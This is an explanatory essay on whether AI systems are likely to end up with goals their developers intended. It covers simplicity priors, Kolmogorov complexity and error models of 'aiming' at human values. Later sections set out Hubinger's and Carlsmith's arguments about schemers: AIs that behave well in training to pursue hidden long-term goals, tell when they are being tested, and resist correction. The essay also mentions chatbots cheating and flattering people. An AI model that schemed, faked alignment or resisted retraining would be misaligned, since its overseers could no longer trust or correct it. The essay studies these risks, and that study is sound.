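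*Kraft's inequality* guarantees that the weights in a prefix-free set never add up to more than 1, even if the set is infinite. The proof can be drawn on a ruler that runs from 0 to 1, with the numbers along it written in binary. Each program gets the stretch of numbers whose digits after the binary point begin with that program. The length of the stretch equals the program's weight. For example, the program 0 has weight 1/2 and gets the left half, while 10 has weight 1/4 and gets the third quarter. Two stretches overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, which can't happen in a prefix-free set, so the lengths of the stretches can't add up to more than the length of the ruler, which is 1.

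Some sequences of coin tosses make the computer run forever, so the weights of all the outputs add up to less than one. Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability distribution.

Any distribution over infinitely many programs has to favour short ones eventually. At most ten programs can have a probability of 10% or more, and at most a thousand can have 0.1% or more, so beyond some length every program must be very unlikely. But a distribution could meet this requirement with 99% of its weight on million-bit programs, so halving the weight with every extra bit is a further assumption.

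### The shortest program

The length of the shortest program that prints a string is the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*. A string of a million 1s has a low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses probably needs a program of about a million bits. Strings that look random can also have low complexity. Bédard's example is the first ten billion digits of pi, which a short formula can produce. But fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there aren't enough short programs.

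Many programs may print the same goal, but by the coding theorem, their combined weight is at most a fixed multiple of the shortest program's weight. Ignoring that multiple, a goal with a complexity of 100 bits has 2^900, or about 10^271, times the weight of one with a complexity of 1,000 bits.

Counting can produce a similar weighting. Suppose we count every string of 1,100 bits equally and let the computer ignore anything after the end of a program. A 100-bit program leaves 1,000 bits free, so 2^1,000 of the strings start with it. Only 2^100 start with any particular 1,000-bit program. The ratio is again 2^900, so counting the strings equally gives far more weight to goals that short programs can describe.

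No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a billion bits, and print that string. The short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. People can find upper limits by writing programs or compressing files, but nobody has measured the complexity of human values, and the figures in this debate are only illustrations.

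### Simple goals and human goals

Bostrom uses this idea pessimistically when he remarks that simple goals would be easier to give an AI than human-like values. A few lines of code can calculate pi forever, but human values need a long program if they are as complex as MIRI claims. If each extra bit halves a goal's weight, the simple goal gets vastly more weight than human values.

Weighting goals by how short their descriptions are gives much more weight to calculating pi than to Bostrom's other example, counting the sand on Boracay. A program written from scratch would have to specify what sand is and which part of the world is Boracay. Nearly all goals about the physical world are complicated by this standard, so the weighting favours goals about numbers over the goals usually found in stories about AI disasters.

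A goal with a short description also needs a mind to pursue it. In a 2012 online discussion of *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft by the researcher Kaj Sotala, one commenter said that random code nearly always crashes when run. Most of the code that doesn't crash gets stuck in simple loops, and most of the rest does something like counting. To learn anything about dangerous AIs, we have to consider only programs that are capable minds, and then ask which goals are simplest for those minds.

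The commenter thought the answer might be reassuring if we consider only minds that can improve themselves and don't destroy themselves. The simplest goal system for such a mind would need some test for self-harm, and vaguer tests usually take fewer bits to describe. Living things are far more like an AI than rocks are, so a vague test would probably count harm to any living thing as self-harm. The resulting AI would protect life, an outcome the commenter called "Greenpeace by default". It might kill the crew of a whaling ship if it had to, but it wouldn't be very destructive.

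Another commenter answered that an AI doesn't need a built-in rule against self-harm, because nearly any goal gives it a reason to survive. No similar reasoning leads from an arbitrary goal to preserving all life. Living things make the world less predictable, so an AI might even have a reason to get rid of them. The first commenter replied that an AI would start out stupid and would have to protect itself before it was clever enough to see why it should.

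This reply isn't very convincing, because developers can keep copies of an AI that is too stupid to look after itself. It is also unclear why the vague test would cover only living things, since a rule against damaging anything at all is vaguer still. The commenter admitted the idea was baseless speculation, but thought the same of the pessimistic argument. Both arguments rely on guesses about which goals have short programs.

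### A pointer to human values

A goal's description can also use information that the AI already has. The *conditional* complexity of a goal is the length of the shortest program that prints it when given some other information as input. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which each binary string in a list is labelled with its last digit. If the strings have no pattern, the list of labels may be hard to describe on its own, but a program that can read the strings only has to copy the last digit of each.

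The same could be true of human values. Gyges argues that it would be hard to make anything that seems reasonably intelligent without giving it a lot of information about humans and their values. If an AI already has a detailed model of people, "what these people want" might be a short pointer to something in that model.

Suppose that human values take a million bits to describe from scratch and paperclips take a thousand. Paperclips then get 2^999,000 times as much weight. Now suppose an AI's model of the world contains about a million concepts, including both paperclips and what people want. Picking out any one of them takes about 20 bits, so the two goals have equal weight. The information about human values is now part of the model, which the AI needs anyway to predict what people will do.

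This makes simplicity a much weaker reason to expect inhuman goals, but it doesn't make human values likely. "What people say they want" and "what people reward" may be just as easy to specify, and "the opposite of what people want" takes only a few more bits. Gyges adds that we can't infer how hard it is to aim at good human values from the fact that the training data contains information about human values.

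For the pointer argument to work, the pointer has to be in the AI's goal from the start. People sometimes confuse the argument with the idea that a clever AI would work out what its makers meant. In the 2012 discussion, a commenter asked why an AI whose only goal was the English sentence "Make people happy" would want to follow it in any way other than the intended one. Sotala replied that an AI doesn't interpret its programming, because it is its programming. People who feel hungry don't check why hunger evolved before they eat, and someone who discovered that they were a robot built to serve a scientist's purposes wouldn't start wanting what the scientist wanted.

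### Working out what someone wants

The phrase "what these people want" may also hide a lot of complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that can already predict everything a person will do. To learn the person's preferences, it has to split the behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

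Suppose Alice keeps eating chocolate after promising herself that she will stop. All of these explanations predict her behaviour equally well:

- Alice wants to be healthy, but she has limited willpower.
- Alice is perfectly rational, and at every moment she wants to do exactly what she does.
- Alice wants nothing, and her planner would produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted.
- Alice wants to do the opposite of what she does, and she always picks the worst action by her own standards.

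Occam's razor doesn't favour the first explanation, though most people would choose it. In any correct explanation, running the planner on the reward function gives Alice's behaviour. From that behaviour, we can construct any of the last three explanations with a few lines of code, so they are at most slightly longer than the shortest correct explanation.

The first is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each of Alice's biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. A full explanation would have to include why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

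An even simpler trick is to reverse both the reward function and the planner. The two reversals cancel out, so the behavior stays the same, and they add very few bits to the description. Alice's real values and their opposite therefore get similar weights.

More observations of Alice can't help, since the machine can already predict everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and so must share some assumptions of this kind.

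An AI that learns from human writing could pick up these assumptions, because it has to predict what people write about each other. "What most people would say Alice wants" might then be a fairly short description of her goals. But many other descriptions are just as short, so something besides simplicity has to select this one. People's judgements about what Alice wants also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

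### The choice of language

All of these lengths depend on the language of the descriptions, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two suitable general-purpose languages, the lengths of a goal's shortest descriptions differ by at most a constant that is the same for every goal. This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for each language in the other, and put it in front of any program written in the interpreted language. The constant is at most the length of the longer interpreter.

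Bédard notes that the constant for two real languages, LISP and Python, may be large, but is irrelevant for long enough strings. Goals may not be long enough. If the constant is 1,000 bits, the theorem allows both rows of this table:

| | Length of goal A | Length of goal B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 100 bits | 1,000 bits | A outweighs B by 2^900 |
| Second language | 1,100 bits | 200 bits | B outweighs A by 2^900 |

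Smaller constants can matter too. Lattimore and Hutter expect the constants in one of their theorems to be around 100 to 500 for a natural choice of machine. Even a 100-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. An ordinary computer will almost certainly give a string of a million coin tosses a weight of about 2^−1,000,000. But someone could build a second computer that prints this string if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program exactly as the ordinary computer would. The second computer can still run every program, but it gives the string a weight of more than 1/2. Someone could use the same method to give a large weight to a description of human values, or of the goal of making paperclips.

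The second computer seems contrived, and Müller tried to find a mathematical reason to prefer the first. He noticed that the contrived computer can easily imitate the ordinary one by putting a 1 in front of each program, while the ordinary computer needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the contrived one. If computers kept turning into others they could imitate, with random bits deciding which, they might spend most of their time as ordinary ones. The share of time spent as each computer could then serve as its weight, and averaging over all computers would remove the arbitrary choice of computer.

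This doesn't work, because the process may never settle. Müller found an endless chain of computers, each mostly imitating a slightly modified version of itself, so the process can move along the chain and never come back. It does settle for some smaller sets of computers. But changing which output string stands for which object turns any such set into another that works equally well, and nothing in the mathematics favours one set over the other. Müller argues that this renaming problem will affect every attempt to remove the dependence on the computer.

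One response is to avoid conclusions that depend on the machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as standard practice among theorists, who prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine and state probabilities only up to a constant factor. This rule is sensible for mathematics, but it would exclude nearly all of the argument about AI goals, because for any two particular goals, one machine gives more weight to the first and another gives more weight to the second.

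### When "simple" means "likely"

Belrose and Pope raise a related objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. If simple things are those with short descriptions, we can't infer that they are likely unless the language we use gives short descriptions to likely things. But then "simple" just means "likely", and we can't use our intuitions about which goals are simple to infer which ones an AI will have.

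One of Bédard's examples shows how this can happen. Eight horses run many races, and someone wants to report the winners in as few bits as possible. The horses' chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. The best code uses one, two, three and four bits for the first four horses, and six bits for each of the others. It averages two bits per race, compared with three if every horse's code were the same length. The favourite has the shortest code because it usually wins. Nobody could use the code to discover which horse is fastest, since we had to know the odds to write it.

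Bédard also proves, more generally, that for any weighting a program can approximate from below, there is a machine whose program lengths produce exactly that weighting. That machine may not be able to run every program, but a machine that can may reserve one starting bit for it, as in Müller's example, which at worst halves the weights. So an optimist and a pessimist about AI could both claim to weight goals by simplicity, and each could name a machine whose weighting supports their view.

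The objection is strongest against people who choose the language to fit their conclusions. If someone chooses a language first, for some independent reason, "AIs will probably have goals that are short in this language" is a prediction that could turn out to be false. Researchers can also measure which solutions training tends to produce in neural networks and call those simple, but then their predictions rest on the measurements, not on the length of descriptions.

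### What evidence can and can't fix

Defenders of the universal prior have a good answer to these worries when the task is prediction. Suppose a badly chosen language makes the true theory's prior probability 2^1,000 times smaller than a rival's. Each time the true theory correctly predicts something that the rival gave only a 50% chance, that ratio halves. After 1,000 such observations, the two theories are equally probable.

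The no-free-lunch theorems do not hold under this prior. They conclude that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all problems, which Lattimore and Hutter trace to the assumption that every problem is equally likely. Under that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give us no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) call the assumption misguided and prefer Solomonoff's approach because it assumes that the world has some structure without specifying which kind.

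Lattimore and Hutter study methods that sort items into two classes after seeing the correct labels for some of them. If all labellings are equally likely, every method gets half of the remaining labels wrong on average. Under the universal prior, some method does better, at least when the set of items is large and only a fixed number of labels are missing. The proof relies on the rule "every label is 1", which is so simple that its weight doesn't shrink towards zero as the number of items grows. If all the labels seen are 1, it therefore helps to guess 1 for the rest. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

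They get a stronger result for a method that always picks the simplest rule that fits the labels it is given. If the true rule has a complexity of *K* bits, there are *n* items, and the method is given a small fraction *θ* of the labels, then its error rate on the remaining items is at most roughly 2*K*/(*nθ*). For example, with a 5,000-bit rule, ten million items and a tenth of the labels, it gets no more than about 1% of the rest wrong. No program can carry out this method exactly, because it requires computing Kolmogorov complexities.

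The labelled examples also have to be a good sample. Lattimore and Hutter imagine the sixteen binary strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first digit. The first eight are all labelled 0, so if the method is given only those, the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. A random sample would very likely have included both labels.

These results show that favouring simple theories is a good way to learn about a structured world, but not that AIs get their goals by a process that favours short programs. An astronomer can correct a bad prior by looking at more stars. Someone estimating the goals of an AI that doesn't exist yet has no comparable observations to make, but can study how developers intend to build it.

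## The view that AI goals are aimed at and not drawn at random

The people who build an AI want it to do something in particular, and they usually keep working on it until it seems to do that. A weighting over all possible minds leaves this out, whether it weights them equally or favours those with short descriptions. Some critics conclude that the share of possible minds with a given goal is almost no evidence about what a real AI will want.

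### Nobody proposes to build a random mind

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) discusses what Goertzel called the "Scary Idea", that a superhuman AI is almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers carefully base it on an explicit theory of friendliness. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, at the time. Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon, who had written a paper with Muehlhauser, defended the idea in a guest lecture to his class at Rutgers University in 2010. When he asked her for an argument, she said that a mind picked at random from mind space had effectively no chance of being friendly to humans.

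Goertzel answered that this was irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give a mind a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, then raise it in a caring way and make it part of society. He said Salamon then fell back on the argument that there was at least some risk, so it was better to be safe than sorry. We have only his account of the exchange, but Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

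Two commenters on the dialogue summed up the remaining disagreement. One wrote that an AI designed on human-like principles will probably be human-like unless something goes wrong. The other replied that if something probably will go wrong, the AI probably won't be human-like. Goertzel's objection shows that a random draw is a bad model of his project, but it doesn't show that the project would succeed.

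He also had a more speculative reason for optimism. He doubted that a very intelligent system could stay devoted to a goal like turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, and he expected a system that revised its goals through experience to drift away from such goals. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this. The same drift could also undermine his own plan, because the system might lose its friendly goals too.

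In *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, Sotala granted that Goertzel had a valid complaint and tried to supply the missing argument. He wanted to show that even an AI built and raised as Goertzel proposed would have a very large chance of being unfriendly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- People will eventually lose control of the AI, so its goals have to be right by then.
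- To give it the right goals, designers have to convey both their intentions and the concepts those intentions are made of.
- Common-sense concepts are complicated, and most have no fully satisfactory definition, so human behaviour fits many different versions of each one.
- An AI that doesn't share human learning tendencies would probably learn a different version, and acting on even a small difference could be catastrophic.
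- The designers couldn't reliably check for such differences, because the AI's concepts would be hard for them to read.

One commenter objected that software often does what people mean without understanding their concepts. Google Maps, for example, doesn't misunderstand a request to go to McDonald's. Another answered that a human travel agent would still do much better, but added that the draft neglected the obvious strategy of having the AI ask people for help in working out what its goals mean.

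Some of Sotala's premises look weaker now than they did in 2012. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith, by then at the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that training on so much human writing probably gives an AI human-like concepts that its preferences can use. Evolution, by contrast, could not make genetic fitness a motive for the animals it shaped, because they had no concept of it. But, as Sotala had already argued, an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too.

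Bostrom argues, under the heading "predictability through design competence", that if an AI's designers can make it stably pursue a goal they have chosen, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. We might even predict something about its behaviour before it exists, by finding out who will build it and what goals they will want it to have. These predictions depend on the designers' competence, which Bostrom doesn't estimate. Competent designers could also choose a bad goal.

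### The chance of hitting a target

Anyone who rejects the random draw can instead estimate the chance of success by treating building an AI like shooting at a target. Suppose goals vary along several dimensions, such as how much a mind cares about honesty or about novelty. The designers aim at a point, and the AI's goals end up some distance away. An *error distribution* describes how likely each possible miss is, and the chance of success is the share of this distribution that falls inside the target region.

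For example, suppose the error on each dimension follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the point the designers aimed at. Its *standard deviation* measures the typical size of an error. Suppose also that the errors are independent, and that humans can accept an error of up to *t* standard deviations in either direction on each of *d* dimensions. If each error has a chance *p* of falling within *t* standard deviations, the chance that all *d* errors do is *p*^*d*.

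| Tolerance on each dimension | 1 dimension | 100 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 95.4% | 0.95% | about 1 in 10^20 |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 76% | 7% |
| 4 standard deviations | 99.994% | 99.4% | 94% |

With 100 dimensions, halving the typical error turns almost certain failure into almost certain success. Two people who disagree by only a factor of two about how accurate the designers are can therefore be confident of opposite outcomes. Someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right should put the chance of success at about 50%.

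The size of the surrounding space doesn't affect the chance that designers hit their target. If each of the 100 dimensions extends a thousand times as far as the tolerance, a uniform random draw has a 1 in 10^300 chance of landing in the target region. If each extends a million times as far, the chance is 1 in 10^600. In both cases, designers who aim at the target succeed 99.4% of the time if the tolerance is four standard deviations of their error.

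The complexity and fragility of human values still matter, because complexity adds dimensions and fragility reduces the tolerance. But the accuracy designers need rises slowly with the number of dimensions. For a 99% chance of success, the tolerance must be about 3.9 standard deviations with 100 dimensions and about 5.7 with a million.

This result depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. If each of the 100 dimensions also had a 1% chance of a complete blunder, the chance of success with a tolerance of four standard deviations would drop from 99.4% to about 36%. A steady bias of two standard deviations on every dimension, even without blunders, would reduce it to 10%.

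An AI's goals could still be random if the designers fail to shape them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the designers' efforts have no effect, and the goals are then drawn more or less at random from mind space. The overall chance of success can't be much above 80%, but it is almost the same whether a random draw succeeds one time in a million or one time in 10^300. The size of mind space therefore still matters very little.

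All of these numbers are made up, and choosing what to count as a dimension is as arbitrary as choosing what to count as one possible mind. But the model has the advantage that its main input is a fact about how people build AIs. Developers can learn something about their typical errors by building and testing systems, whereas no experiment can show how to weight all possible minds correctly.

### Errors with a common cause

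The errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same people, data and training method affect all of them. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of success with 100 dimensions and a tolerance of two standard deviations rises from under 1% to about 26%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is nearly 80%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the chance is 95.4%, the same as for one dimension. The statistician Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 that when normal errors are centred on the target and the tolerance is the same on both sides, correlated errors never make success less likely than independent ones.

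Yudkowsky and Soares accept that success at one part of the problem tends to go together with success at others. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they return to the example of an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty. They don't think this outcome is plausible, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right would almost surely be able to stop the AI from going ahead before they had finished.

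This makes it misleading to multiply many small chances together, but it doesn't make success likely, because a shared cause can also introduce a shared bias. For instance, a training method that rewards the appearance of good values might push the errors on many dimensions the wrong way every time, in which case Šidák's theorem wouldn't apply.

### How good the aim is

Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers using anything like current methods have very poor aim. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their description of three gaps. What developers imagine they are asking for may differ from what they train the AI to do, and the motives that develop inside the AI may differ from both. It may also be hard to predict how the AI will act on those motives once it has more power.

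In the model, each gap adds its own error. Suppose the three errors on each dimension are independent and equally large, and the tolerance is four standard deviations of a single error. The combined error has a standard deviation √3 times as large, so the tolerance is only about 2.3 of its standard deviations. With 100 dimensions, the chance of success is 99.4% if only one gap adds an error, but about 12% if all three do.

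Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Prehistoric humans were good at passing on their genes, which is what evolution "trained" them to do, but their descendants invented birth control. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement, they suggest that chatbots similarly have strange drives that mostly coincide with helpfulness under ordinary conditions. They argue that acting friendly needn't make a chatbot kind, just as playing a grizzled sea captain on request doesn't make it one. They also list cases of chatbots cheating, flattering people and reinforcing their delusions.

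On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that even if an AI mostly does what people want in training, it might not do what they want at all if it became more capable. If so, the errors grow with the AI's abilities, and measurements on today's systems will overstate how accurately developers aim an AI's goals.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that evolution is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can shape motives only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. *Gradient descent*, the usual way to train a neural network, directly adjusts all the network's weights to improve its performance on the training data. They think this is more like learning in a brain. We can reliably predict that someone who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will think so too.

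This is a good reply to the argument from evolution, because evolution's errors give little reason to expect errors of the same size from a much finer tool. But fine control over the weights doesn't guarantee fine control over motives. Training corrects only the mistakes that affect performance on the training data. If several motives would produce the same behaviour on that data, training can fit it very precisely and still leave the wrong motive in place.

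In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the LessWrong user S.K. answers the reply point by point. S.K. counters the example of lending with extramarital sex, which people have often had in societies that condemned it. This shows that a moral upbringing doesn't reliably control behaviour, though people who break a rule may still sincerely believe in it.

The two sides also disagree about whether chatbots' failures are alien. Barnett and colleagues say that every failure Yudkowsky and Soares list is recognisably human. For example, one chatbot made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", but Hitler was human. S.K. replies that hardly any ordinary person would respond that way to similar instructions, and that some chatbots' fascination with spirals is hard to explain as a human drive. S.K. adds that human drives wouldn't be very reassuring, given how many Germans supported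 the Nazis. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly thought that one superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be a disaster. Developers have to aim accurately enough to give an AI acceptable goals, and making it human-like is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

Barnett and colleagues are more persuasive when they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour too easily. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many goals could make an AI enjoy playing a nice character, and that most of these would lead to bad results if a powerful AI pursued them. This is another claim about proportions, although it covers far fewer goals than the whole of mind space. Barnett and colleagues compare it to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, on the grounds that most possible goals related to sharing cookies aren't generous. Nobody would take that suspicion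 seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

We trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about people and why they bake for each other, but how much we know about AIs' motives is in dispute. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that no existing AI could take over or survive on its own, so it would gain nothing by trying. If S.K. is right, we should expect very few attempts whether or not these AIs have dangerous goals, so the lack of attempts is only weak evidence that developers gave them the goals they aimed for.

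But pessimists can't use this answer for every kind of good behaviour. Carlsmith complains that some people treat each strange episode with a chatbot as important evidence of misaligned motives but learn nothing from the cases where alignment has been easy. If odd behaviour is evidence of bad aim, its absence must be at least slight evidence against it.

### Trying more than once

Developers can be less accurate in setting an AI's goals if they can try again. Barnett and colleagues argue that people made cars and planes safer by fixing what went wrong in successive versions, and that the same process made OpenAI's models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They expect a long middle stage in which AIs are powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, rather like Microsoft today. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can test their ideas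 only on AIs too weak to defeat them, and that those ideas then have to work the first time they are used on an AI strong enough to do so.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of producing an acceptable AI, the attempts are independent, and a test catches every failure before it does any harm. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. If the test instead passes one unacceptable AI in ten, an AI that passes has only about a 9% chance of being acceptable, because unacceptable AIs outnumber acceptable ones 99 to 1. If the test passes only one unacceptable AI in ten thousand, that chance rises to 99%.

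So poor aim may be tolerable if the tests are good enough. This makes Sotala's last premise, that people can't verify an AI's concepts, one of the most important in his argument. S.K. adds that AIs can probably tell when people are testing them, so a test might show only how they behave when observed. But people could also improve their aim by learning from failures, which the calculation leaves out.

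### Aiming at something easier

Developers can also aim for a wider range of acceptable goals. Carlsmith thinks it is plausible that AIs built by current methods will have strange motives, but he doesn't think disaster follows. An AI with strange motives will behave oddly in some situations. It will cause a catastrophe only if it does so in the situations that matter, and in a way that involves seizing power. He compares this to image classifiers, which can label a specially altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus. No human would make that mistake, but the classifier may still sort ordinary photographs well.

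He thinks an AI needs perfect values only if we plan to let it run the universe. He would rather aim for AIs that follow instructions safely and don't resist correction, including ones that refuse an immoral order but still let people retrain them. He says nobody has yet given a convincing argument for the "fragility of corrigibility", the idea that an AI would stop accepting correction if its design were slightly wrong.

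He does see a serious difficulty, which is that an AI pursuing a long-term goal tenaciously and creatively has a reason to stop people from interfering. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that accepting correction requires a kind of impairment to an AI's ability to steer, and that this impairment looks hard to maintain as the AI becomes more capable. In the model, resistance to correction is a bias that grows over time. Even a target large enough to hit easily despite random errors may be hard to hit if something keeps pushing the shot to one side.

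### Near misses

An AI whose goals are close to human values but slightly wrong might do more harm than one whose goals are nothing like them. An AI that wanted only paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to keep people alive to suffer. An AI that cared about people in slightly the wrong way might keep them alive indefinitely in conditions they hated. Aiming at human values could make this sort of outcome more likely than drawing goals at random would.

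Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples of what could go wrong, in reply to the hope that an AI with millions of preferences might spend at least a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". Such an AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's desires for spite and vengeance along with their desire for love, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might also decide that all animals are people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares describe these as illustrations, not predictions. The examples show that caring about people can go wrong in many ways, but not how likely any of them is.

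If near misses are bad enough, improving the aim can at first make things worse. Suppose human extinction has a value of 0, success 1, and a near miss −0.1. A random mind would almost certainly cause extinction, so its expected value is about 0. Designers who must get 100 independent dimensions right, each within a tolerance of two standard deviations, succeed 0.95% of the time. When they fail, they typically get four or five dimensions wrong. If every such failure counts as a near miss, the expected value is about −0.09. With a tolerance of three standard deviations, the expected value rises to 0.74.

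That calculation treats every near miss as worse than extinction, which is far too pessimistic if small errors in values often do little harm. Near misses would also be rarer if errors are linked, because the AI would tend to get either nearly everything right or a great deal wrong.

A sign error is an exception to this pattern. If designers described human values perfectly but accidentally reversed the sign, the AI would seek the worst outcomes by human standards, even though its code differed from the correct version by a single character.

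## Counting only the goals that fit an AI's training

Training responds only to how an AI behaves, whatever goal developers aim for. Developers correct or discard an AI that behaves badly, so the newer counting argument, which Hubinger and Carlsmith discuss, covers only the minds that would do well in training.

### Prior weight and fit

A goal is *training-compatible* if an AI with that goal would behave well enough in training for its developers to keep it. In a simple model, a goal's weight after training is proportional to

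prior weight × fit to the training.

The prior weight represents the training method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If every goal has a fit of either 1 or 0, this is ordinary conditioning, which keeps the ratios between the weights of the goals with a fit of 1 unchanged.

Suppose the intended goal has a prior weight of 2^−5, or 1 in 32, while 100 rival goals have a weight of 2^−15 each, or 1 in 32,768, and all of them fit the training perfectly. The rivals outnumber the intended goal 100 to 1, but their combined weight is only about 0.3%. The intended goal's weight is about 3.1%, roughly 10 times as much.

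Changing the number of rivals or the fit can reverse this:

| Rival goals | Fit of the intended goal | Fit of each rival | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 10 to 1 for the intended goal |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | even |
| 31,744 | 1 | 1 | 31 to 1 for the rivals |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 to 1 for the rivals |

The third row is the worst case for an intended goal that fits the training perfectly. Because the prior weights can't add up to more than one, the goal's chance after training is at least the 1 in 32 it started with, even with infinitely many rivals. The last row shows the danger when a rival fits better. If the people rating an AI sometimes prefer flattery to honest answers, an honest AI fits the training worse than a flatterer and may end up unlikely even if its prior was high.

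### Hubinger's three kinds of AI

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* is about *schemers*, AIs that behave well in training because it serves another goal they have. He borrows an analogy from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates really want to help, some only want the child to be pleased with them, and some want the company for their own purposes. A skilled enough schemer does everything in the interview that an honest candidate would.

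If a schemer behaves in training exactly like an AI with the intended goal, both fit the training data equally well. More data of the same sort can't distinguish them, so which is more likely depends on the prior.

Hubinger compares three kinds of AI that would all perform perfectly in training, and names them after people who follow the Bible for different reasons. A Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. A Luther wants to do what the Bible says, so he studies it. A Pascal would rather do mathematics but follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

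There is only one Christ, Hubinger reasons, because his goals have to match God's exactly. There are several Luthers, since there are several equivalent ways to point to the Bible. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can want almost anything in the long run. Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Training is varied enough that only an AI that fully understands what its developers want will do well.
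2. All three kinds of AI need about the same knowledge of the world and the same planning ability, so they differ mainly in their goals.
3. A Christ's goal has to include everything the developers want, and a Luther's has to point to it correctly, but a Pascal's can be any long-term goal.
4. Training favours goals that take fewer bits to specify.
5. Training therefore favours Pascals.

The harder it is to describe what the developers want, the more bits a Christ needs, while a Pascal needs no more. The comparison with Luthers is less clear, because an AI that already understands people might need only a short pointer to what they want. Hubinger thinks getting the pointer right is difficult. A duckling can find its mother by following the first thing it sees, but it will follow a human if it sees one first.

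He concedes that schemers' one disadvantage is that they are slower, because they have to work out that behaving well now will help them later. He doesn't expect this to be enough, since developers build bigger networks so that they can do more computation.

Hubinger describes the problem as being "some number of bits underwater". Ten bits would mean that training favours schemers by a factor of 1,024, which he thinks a modest change to the training might overcome. Ten thousand bits would mean a factor of about 10^3,010, and developers might have to redesign the whole process. He doesn't know how many bits it is. He has another argument for expecting schemers that doesn't depend on counting them and is based on the order in which an AI learns things.

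### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith considers an AI that gets rewards for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, the period over which training scores its behaviour. If the AI isn't a schemer, it has to want gold coins in this episode, the reward itself, or something else that goes closely with them. If it is a schemer, it could want almost anything, as long as it wants it after the episode ends. He calls this the "strict counting argument":

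1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to do well in training.
2. Schemers can do well with a very wide range of goals.
3. So more of the possible AIs that do well are schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The second premise holds only if scheming is a good strategy for an AI with such goals. For example, the AI might need to expect that behaving well will prevent training from changing its goals. If training would change them anyway, the AI has less reason to pretend.

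Carlsmith doesn't see how to justify the step from 3 to 4. The natural way to do so is to assume that training is equally likely to produce each of the AIs in the count, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect how likely training is to produce them. If we treat all the AIs alike because we don't know which ones training favours, we could also treat the kinds alike, because we don't know which *kind* it favours either. As with the restaurants, spreading probability evenly over kinds gives a different answer.

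He also worries that the argument underestimates how strongly training selects among goals. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind, and each step of gradient descent can eliminate half of the remaining possibilities. Then 100 extra steps would be enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may include more than a million.

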